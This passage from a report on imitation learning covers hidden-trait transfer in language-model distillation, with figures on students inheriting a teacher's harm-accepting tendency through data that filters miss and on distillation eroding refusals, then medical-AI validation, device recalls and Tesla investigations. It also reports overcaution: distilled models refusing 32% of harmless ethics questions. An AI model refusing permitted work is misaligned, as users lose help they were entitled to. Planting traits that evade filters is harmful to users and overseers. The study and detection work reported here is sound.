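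| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the teacher's animal training | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the original training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it can also occur when they don't. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so such transfer may be weaker in ordinary use.

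The first row of the table doesn't conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that shared initial weights didn't improve agreement. In that row, the student starts from the finished model, and the teacher is a slightly adjusted version of the same model. This is closer to their other case, in which a student that started near the teacher's final weights copied the teacher almost perfectly.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies carry the preference. They counted how often the teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's sequences with random ones drawn at those frequencies. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. A filter that inspects one sequence at a time would not flag them, because the signal lies in how often each number appears across thousands of sequences. Earlier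 studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so frequencies may matter less in those models.

### Willingness to accept harm

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a similar effect with a more serious trait than a liking for owls and with more realistic training data. They used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of the language model Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people in order to meet a goal and the other to avoid that risk. The two versions did about equally well on tests of knowledge and refused openly harmful requests about equally often.

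Each version then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained students built from different, smaller base models on these answers. They then tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

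The students took on their teachers' tendencies even though their distillation data contained no such choices. The student Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. When the teachers were built from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and it was almost absent in Granite.

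The students' refusals of openly harmful requests did not follow the same pattern, so a company that tested only refusals could miss the change.

### Filters and later safety training

Tang and Yen's data already contained only correct answers with no unsafe content, so the most obvious filter would have removed nothing. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", at about 2% of positions in the answers. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap in harm avoidance narrowed from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't narrow it.

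To use this filter, builders need a second version of the teacher with the opposite tendency, which few would have. They would also need to know which tendency to look for.

Tang and Yen also had other models paraphrase the answers before training. In every combination they tried, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one. Paraphrasing sometimes introduced changes of its own, depending on which model did it.

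Safety training after distillation had mixed results. The table shows how often students avoided harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher or from the original, unmodified Qwen3-32B:

| Later training | Qwen, harm-accepting teacher | Qwen, original teacher | Granite, harm-accepting teacher | Granite, original teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.6% | 28.1% | 44.7% |
| Imitating safe answers | 3.5% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
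| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 39.3% | 52.1% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

Training on examples of safe answers backfired badly, and also made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. After training on pairs of answers, Granite, which had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, avoided harm more often than an untreated student of the original teacher. But Granite also became more cautious in scenarios where only property was at risk, and the difference between the two teachers' students remained. A third method, which used pairs written specifically for this kind of choice, didn't remove the difference either.

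### Uncertainty

A student model that doesn't learn its teacher's uncertainty may give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Whether this happens depends on what the builders record from the teacher.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained small "student" language models on one answer per question from a larger "teacher" model. When they sampled many answers from each model, the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. But in another experiment, 20 students trained on the same teacher outputs had about as much variation as the teacher, or slightly more. Simple classifiers also kept most of their teachers' uncertainty.

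These results are less contradictory than they seem. One answer to a question shows little about how much the teacher's answers to it vary, but a student that sees many similar questions can still learn how often the answers differ. In Cui and Pei's tests, when five answers per question were recorded instead of one, the students' answers varied more like the teacher's and were closer to the correct ones.

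Copying the teacher's confidence is not always desirable. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher was on average 74.5% confident on a set of maths problems but right only 44.7% of the time. Its student was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student did better, with 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, by learning from a small extra network trained to read answers from the teacher's internal activity. With a better teacher, distillation can preserve good calibration, meaning a match between confidence and accuracy. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports this for image classifiers whose training images were blends of two originals.

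### Refusals and unfamiliar inputs

Many students are already finished products with safety training of their own, and distillation can weaken it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models on harmless instructions. Afterwards, the models complied with harmful requests more often:

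| Student and test | Before | After, in chat format | After, as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Chat format includes the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Leaving them out of training preserved more of the refusals, but the students then improved less at following instructions. The teacher was not the main cause, since ordinary training on the same data in chat format, without a teacher, raised Gemma's figure to 53.2% and Qwen's to 31.9%. Llama's rose only to 22.5%, so distillation did seem to raise that model's figure further.

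*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after training on a teacher's safe answers. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones, but the student became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests.

It's easy to mistake a change in overall caution for a change in judgement. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a simple way to separate the two. If *R* is the share of ordinary requests that a model answers and *S* is the share of hazardous ones that it refuses, their theory gives

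ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)) + ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)) = *K*

where *K* measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. They estimated *K* at about 3.5 for one existing model. Such a model could handle 85% of each kind correctly. If its builders made it cautious enough to refuse 95% of hazardous requests, it would answer only about 63% of ordinary ones. The theory predicts that a student that is too small will lose *K* itself, especially over several generations of distillation, but Du and colleagues did not test this on distilled models.

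Distillation can also make models more cautious on some questions and less cautious on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with similar models without this training. When asked about events after their training data ended, the distilled models declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Yet they refused 32% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5% for the others. A good abstention rule would do nearly the opposite. However, when a prompt contained examples of disclosing personal data, the distilled models leaked such data about half as often as the others.

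Altering familiar inputs can expose further differences between student and teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites a test of distilled models for computer code that changed their inputs in ways that should not affect their behaviour. The test found discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher that accuracy scores had missed.

### Style and ability

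In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style better than its ability. A fluent but inaccurate model is dangerous because users may mistake its confident tone for accuracy.

Later work has shown that this is not a general rule. Tang and Yen trained student models on step-by-step solutions, then tested them on science questions that were not in the training data. Training on paraphrased answers raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, six to ten for Ministral-8B, and at most five for Granite. Training on the original answers also improved nearly all the students in subjects it had left out, such as law and history. Imitating style alone could not have produced these gains, because the questions had definite right answers.

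But the gains were mostly limited to questions of the same general type. Scores on a harder science test and on a test of following instructions changed little. Some of the improvement may come from the student models learning to use knowledge they already had by reasoning for longer. Gudibande and colleagues' warning still applies to abilities that the training data don't cover.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's own text

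A student that trains only on its teacher's text never sees what follows its own mistakes, so errors can accumulate in long answers as they do in behavioural cloning. On-policy distillation addresses this by training on text that the student has written:

1. The student continues a prompt in its own words.
2. At each token, the teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
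3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student writes new text, and the process repeats.

This is essentially DAgger with a language model as the expert. It works best if builders can see the teacher's probabilities.

The loss usually reverses the KL divergence, so that each term is *qⱼ* ln(*qⱼ*/*pⱼ*). The reversed loss mainly penalises the student for favouring an answer more than the teacher does, and penalises it less for leaving possibilities out. The overconfident student in the mushroom example, with 98% on chanterelle, has a divergence of only 0.30 in this direction, compared with 0.74 in the original. Reversing the loss may therefore keep a student from rambling but do less to preserve its uncertainty.

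The theory behind DAgger gives good reason to expect less drift. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites two 2024 papers to support the view that on-policy training can reduce the mismatch between training and use. But it notes that nobody in the research it reviewed had tested whether this helps a student inherit its teacher's calibration.

Distillation can make calibration worse. Some builders give the teacher extra information, such as a worked solution, while it grades a student that doesn't have it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) explains that the student then learns to be as confident as the teacher without having the teacher's evidence.

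On-policy training doesn't stop unwanted traits from passing from teacher to student either, even though the teacher writes none of the text. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In Tang and Yen's version, Granite avoided harm in 42.5% of scenarios when the harm-avoiding teacher graded it and 33.4% when the harm-accepting one did. For Qwen, the figures were 35.8% and 28.4%. These gaps are smaller than when the students trained on the teachers' written answers, but the training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy training is safer.

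### Tests that would have caught these failures

Ordinary accuracy scores would have missed most of these problems, but fairly simple tests could have detected them:

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Student is accurate but doesn't match the teacher | Measure agreement, and compare it with that of students of a different teacher |
| Student repeats the teacher's errors | Measure agreement only where the teacher is wrong, and compare it with that of a student trained without the teacher |
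| Student acquires a hidden preference | Ask about the preference, and compare the answers with those of a student of the unmodified teacher |
| Student accepts harm to reach a goal | Use scenarios where the goal conflicts with safety, as well as direct harmful requests |
| Student is too confident | Compare confidence with accuracy, and sample many answers to the same question |
| Student refuses the wrong requests | Test harmful, harmless and unanswerable requests before and after distillation, in the format that users will see |
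| Student copies style without ability | Use new questions with definite answers, including subjects outside the training data |
| Student drifts in long answers | Let it write at full length, and check whether errors become more frequent towards the end |

Most of these tests require only the student, the teacher and some extra computing time. Hidden traits are harder to test for, because the tester has to know what to ask. Tang and Yen looked for a willingness to accept harm because they had put it into the teacher themselves. A builder who downloads someone else's teacher doesn't know which traits to look for. Testing the teacher first would help by revealing some of them, but the teacher's traits don't fully predict the student's. Tang and colleagues taught teachers to like bears using documents that stated the preference at either the beginning or the end. The teachers liked bears about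 equally in both cases, but passed on much less of the preference when the documents stated it at the beginning. Builders therefore need to test each student as well, even if they have used the same teacher safely before.

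## Records of devices and models in use

Once a product is used on patients or roads, it encounters conditions that its builders never thought to test. Records of its use can reveal failures that no laboratory looked for, but seldom their cause. A recall notice or crash report usually can't show whether a fitted model failed, let alone whether it failed because nobody understood what it was imitating.

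### What the records contain

| Record | How it arises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside validation | Independent researchers compare a product's outputs with what happened to patients | Covers few sites, and only products that researchers can get data on |
| Adverse event report | A manufacturer, hospital or user reports a death, injury or malfunction | Many problems go unreported, and nobody knows the number of uses |
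| Recall | A manufacturer removes or corrects a product | Seldom identifies which part of the product failed |
| Safety investigation | A regulator examines a pattern of incidents | Slow, and may start from a handful of cases |

Counts of reports mean little without the number of uses. If one device has 50 reports from a million uses and another has five from 10,000, the second has ten times as many reports per use.

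Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the main US database of adverse events, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that involved AI-enabled devices. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports are labelled "death", but their descriptions give no reason to think that the device, a home glucose monitor, was involved. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease because a human analyst made a mistake.

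That glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes account for 594 of the 943 reports. (According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but in its table the four largest product types account for only 82%.) Babic and colleagues caution that the two products may not be worse than others, since their makers may report more diligently.

Some failures can't appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single healthy patient proves it, because the device gave each patient a 20% chance of not having the disease.

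### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Outside validation can detect such failures because it covers every patient, including those with no reported problem. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model adds up weighted entries from a patient's record to give a risk score between 0 and 100. Epic fitted the weights to data from three healthcare organisations.

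Epic meant the model to predict a disease, but a model fitted to hospital records can end up copying doctors, since many entries in those records exist only because of a doctor's decision.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than the company had reported. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with alerts, or about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

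Part of the gap between the two results came from how each side defined sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis begins.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked whether the model told doctors anything they didn't already suspect. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospitals, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the first of these orders as a sign of suspicion and scored the model over three periods:

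| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last period, 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, about the same share as if a hospital had flagged patients at random.

### Why ordinary validation hides the problem

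A sepsis alert can score well without giving doctors any new information. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 2,000 patients will meet the criteria for sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics beforehand for 80 of those 100 patients, and for 190 of the other 1,900. An alert triggered by these antibiotic orders would catch 80% of sepsis cases, with false alarms for 10% of the other patients, and would have an AUROC of 0.85.

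Testing on held-out records wouldn't expose this rule, because those records contain the same orders at the same points in patients' stays. A test would have to remove everything recorded after doctors first suspected the condition, as Kamran and colleagues did. The rule resembles the cloned driver's, which was to brake when the brake light was on. If doctors came to trust the alert and waited for it before ordering antibiotics, the alert would never come, because it depends on those orders.

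Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, but these orders explain only part of its poor result, since any model has less data early in a stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 before patients met the criteria to 0.47 before the first order. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

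To avoid this trap, the builders needed to know how entries get into a hospital record, and that an antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects infection. They didn't need to know much about how sepsis works.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned versions at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits:

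| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before patients met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC barely falls when the researchers count only scores from before the doctors' first order, so the new version isn't just detecting cases that doctors already suspect. It also beat the old version at every site. But a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

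As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of the Epic sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The old version was less accurate at hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

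The evidence for the new version still depends on doctors, though less obviously. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would be recorded as not having sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

The timing of the label is also questionable. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the criteria that many models train on. An alert two hours before that point would count as early in a validation study, but it might come five hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

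Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another way that validation can overstate the model's performance. They tested an untuned copy of the new version on 31,951 stays while it ran silently, so alerts couldn't affect what doctors did. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86. But for patients with sepsis, this method considers only the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. When the researchers instead judged predictions throughout each stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

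Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it fires, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. In Tuttle and colleagues' test, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct. Wong and colleagues got better results when they scored individual predictions (0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window), perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

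### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Several groups have studied recalls using the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. Their samples overlap heavily, so their results are not independent.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

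*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

Much of the two-thirds difference in recall rates between devices with and without clinical testing may come from the kind of device. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. If scanners with AI features are less likely to have clinical studies than standalone programs, hardware faults would make untested devices look worse. After allowing for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year risk of recall for a typical device at 3.7% with a clinical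 study and 4.9% without one. Devices with no information about a study had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of devices with one, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for whether the device included hardware. Their figure of 2.8 may therefore overstate the link. If most recalls happen for other reasons, clinical testing could still prevent many failures without reducing recalls by much.

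### Separating a bad model from a flat battery

The stated reasons suggest that most recalls do have other causes. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, list reasons for 40 recalled devices, including:

| Reported problem | Likely type of fault |
|---|---|
| Low battery life | Hardware |
| Lubricating grease left marks on head scans | Hardware |
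| Composed images could be flipped | Ordinary software |
| Program could bring up another patient's scan | Ordinary software |
| Unintended video frames led to incorrect estimates | Ordinary software feeding bad inputs to a model, or the model itself |
| Low sensitivity delayed diagnosis | Possibly a learned mapping |

Only a few of the 40 entries could plausibly describe a learned mapping that gave the wrong output for a valid input, and those are too short to confirm that they do.

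None of the official root-cause categories for device recalls is specific to learned models. A network that misreads an unusual tumour and a program that opens the wrong patient's file could both be recorded as "software design". Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by recorded root cause. "Software design" accounted for 42%, compared with 7% for all devices cleared by the same route, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%.

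Other failures of learned models may be recorded as "use error". Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly linked to recalls. They suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in settings that differ from the original ones, which an engineer would describe as using it outside its operating envelope.

The microbe-identification system may be the clearest example in these records of a system failing on unfamiliar inputs. It compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and many of its reported misidentifications seem to come from gaps in that library. When a microbe's profile is missing, the system returns the closest match it has. Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the consequences were.

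The small number of clear cases is weak evidence that learned mappings rarely fail. Anyone can report a flat battery, but no single patient's record would have shown that Epic's first model gave doctors no useful warning. A gradual decline in performance is just as hard to notice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model used across the US veterans' health system that produced more false positives over time.

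A much more informative kind of record comes from 16 clinics in Kenya that used a language model for advice. Reviewers judged its recommendations harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that researchers attributed to the model. The reviewers could calculate a rate of harmful advice because they knew the number of visits. They could also see how often clinicians stopped such advice, because they separated it from its consequences.

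### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that steers, changes lanes and follows a route while a human supervises. Tesla has described recent versions as a neural network trained on millions of video clips, so much of its driving behavior probably comes from imitating human drivers.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua reported that month in *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* that the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The agency also planned to examine how the system behaved at railway crossings. An earlier investigation, from October 2024, concerned four crashes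 in poor visibility.

The new investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still covered the controversy in September 2026, but press coverage does not make clear whether the agency has reached a conclusion.

These records cannot show that imitation caused the crashes. A car might run a red light because its network learned from drivers who did the same, because glare hid the signal, or because it followed a signal meant for another lane. Each cause would need a different fix, but the crash reports would look much the same. Investigators could distinguish the causes by changing one input at a time, such as the colour of the light, but they would need the exact version of the software the car was running. Tesla updated that software in the same week that the investigation opened.

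Sometimes the network may not have been in control. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla killed a woman in her home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed.

Fifty-eight reports from 2.88 million cars are weak evidence of how often the system fails, because many owners may rarely use it and most violations that don't end in a crash probably go unreported. A useful comparison with human drivers would need the distance driven with the system engaged, on similar roads.

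An investigation may end without establishing the cause of a problem. In July 2026, NHTSA ended a four-year investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, which does not explain why the cars braked.

In September 2026 NHTSA began examining the Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The agency's file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), shows that Tesla itself certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA wants to see the process and technical data behind that certification, and will consider whether Tesla was right to treat some standards as inapplicable. The file doesn't cover how the driving software selects its actions. The usual fallback for Full Self-Driving is to hand control to a person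 in the driver's seat, which is impossible in a car without these controls.

### What regulators ask for

US rules for medical devices mostly require evidence of performance, and often little of it. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, this route requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, not a prospective demonstration that the new one works in patients. Developers don't have to know the mechanism behind the function their model imitates. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half of AI-enabled devices at the time of authorisation, and only 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

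In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices such as automated insulin systems, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how patients vary and what the device should fall back to if automatic control fails. Following this guidance in practice takes some knowledge of the patient's physiology, but a manufacturer could do so without being able to explain how a fitted controller chooses each dose.

Learned models also change after sale. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which about 45% of AI-enabled radiology devices had received software updates. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA can authorise them all at once. The plan has to show how the manufacturer will check that an updated model still performs well, but it doesn't have to explain why the model works. TechTarget reports that the FDA finalised non-binding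 guidance at the end of 2024 to simplify the authorisation of AI-enabled devices. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the principles for change control plans as far from settled.

Once a device is on sale, its US manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance also recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance because, the FDA says, models are "highly dependent on the characteristics of data used to train them". Monitoring could catch slow declines that individual reports miss if someone can establish the right answers, which for sepsis would mean finding the patients whom doctors never suspected of having it.

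Chen and colleagues explain that US rules require manufacturers to investigate why a product failed to meet its requirements. An engineer can usually find out why a handle cracked, but an investigation of a learned model may establish only that it performed badly on a certain group of patients. That is often enough to warn users, but it may not be enough to predict the next group the model will fail on.

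Europe's medical device law also requires monitoring after sale, and manufacturers must issue public safety notices when they correct a problem. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems. These systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This is closer to requiring understanding than anything in the US rules above, but a manufacturer could comply by explaining what a score means and when to distrust it, without knowing how the source works.

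The European notices can also help regulators elsewhere. Ren and colleagues searched the notices of 18 countries and matched them to devices on the FDA's list. In the United States, manufacturers had recalled 28% of the devices that had a European notice but no US adverse event report, compared with 2.7% of those that had neither. Regulators who pooled these records might spot a failing device sooner, even if they couldn't tell whether its model or its hardware was at fault.

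## What medicine's experience with unexplained treatments shows

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain, and many of these are safe enough for everyday use. That record is probably the best argument that builders can make an imitating system safe by testing it, without understanding what it imitates. But doctors have also harmed patients by trusting mistaken explanations, and only people who understand part of how the body handles an unexplained treatment can predict some of its dangers.

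### London's argument

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that hospitals should not reject an accurate AI system just because nobody can explain its decisions. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely have such complete knowledge. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes London's view that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes is "in its infancy". London concluded that careful tests of whether a treatment works are often more reliable than the theory behind it. If hospitals insist on explanations, they may choose a less accurate system and miss diseases that a better one would have caught.

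Doctors prescribe lithium to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder. In the 1940s, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that mania came from a toxic substance that also appeared in patients' urine. While testing this on guinea pigs, he used a lithium salt because it dissolved easily, and noticed that the animals became calm. He gave lithium to ten people with mania and reported in 1949 that they improved. His toxin theory was wrong, and the guinea pigs may have seemed calm only because the lithium had made them ill. But later controlled trials confirmed that lithium helps patients, and *Black-box assisted medical decisions* notes that researchers still cannot explain why.

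London asked for what this report calls a tested operating envelope, even for accurate systems. He wanted regulators to restrict each system to the decisions it had been tested for, developers to look for the conditions in which it fails, and hospitals to compare it with standard care in prospective trials.

He also warned that theories can do harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking out more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

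### Brain stimulators

Deep brain stimulation supports London's argument. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and an implanted device sends regular electrical pulses through them. Mo and colleagues write that people with Parkinson's disease have used it for thousands of patient-years. Yet *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (Ramirez-Zamora, Giordano and colleagues, 2018) reports that "fundamental questions" about how the stimulation works, and about the diseases themselves, have held the field back.

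When nobody knows why a treatment works, its success in one disease is a poor guide to its success in another. Mo and colleagues cite a trial of deep brain stimulation in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, with electrodes placed in a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. The trial did not meet its main goal, though patients aged 65 and over may have benefited.

The developers of responsive neurostimulation, a treatment for epilepsy, did have an explanation for how it worked, but that explanation now seems largely wrong. The device sits in the skull and records from electrodes placed where the patient's seizures begin. When it detects a pattern a doctor has programmed it to look for, it delivers a brief burst of electricity. According to *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy* (Rao and Rolston, 2023), the developers intended the device to be a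 "seizure stopper", much as a defibrillator stops a dangerous heart rhythm.

In the main trial, 191 patients received the implant, and for 12 weeks neither they nor the people assessing them knew whose device was switched on. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* reports that seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and 17.3% without it. The share of patients whose seizures fell by at least half did not differ between the groups. On these results alone, the device would look only modestly useful, but the benefit kept growing:

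| Time since implantation | Fall in seizures, earlier trials | Fall in seizures, later study |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | | 62.5% |
| 1 year | 44% | |
| 2 years | 53% | |
| 3 years | 58% | 82% |
| 9 years | 75% | |

The nine-year figure comes from *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy* (Nair, Laxer and colleagues, 2020), which followed patients from the early trials. The later study, which the FDA required after approving the device, involved 324 people with implants. NeurologyLive's *Neurostimulation Shows Sustained Seizure Reductions in Drug-Resistant Focal Epilepsy* (2026) describes its results.

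Neither long-term study had a comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from changes in medication, patients' expectations, or the tendency of people who enrol at their worst to get better anyway. The average could also be inflated if patients left because the device wasn't helping. Only 162 of the 256 patients completed the nine years, but Nair and colleagues found similar improvement when they included the last result from each patient who left.

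### What the recordings showed

A defibrillator works at once, so a device that stopped seizures in the same way should not have needed years to reach its full effect. The amount of stimulation is also hard to reconcile with the original explanation. Nair and colleagues report an average of 1,028 detections a day. A typical response was two bursts of a tenth of a second each, for a total of about 3.4 minutes of stimulation daily. Before treatment, these patients had averaged fewer than two seizures a day, so nearly all the stimulation must have occurred when no seizure was under way.

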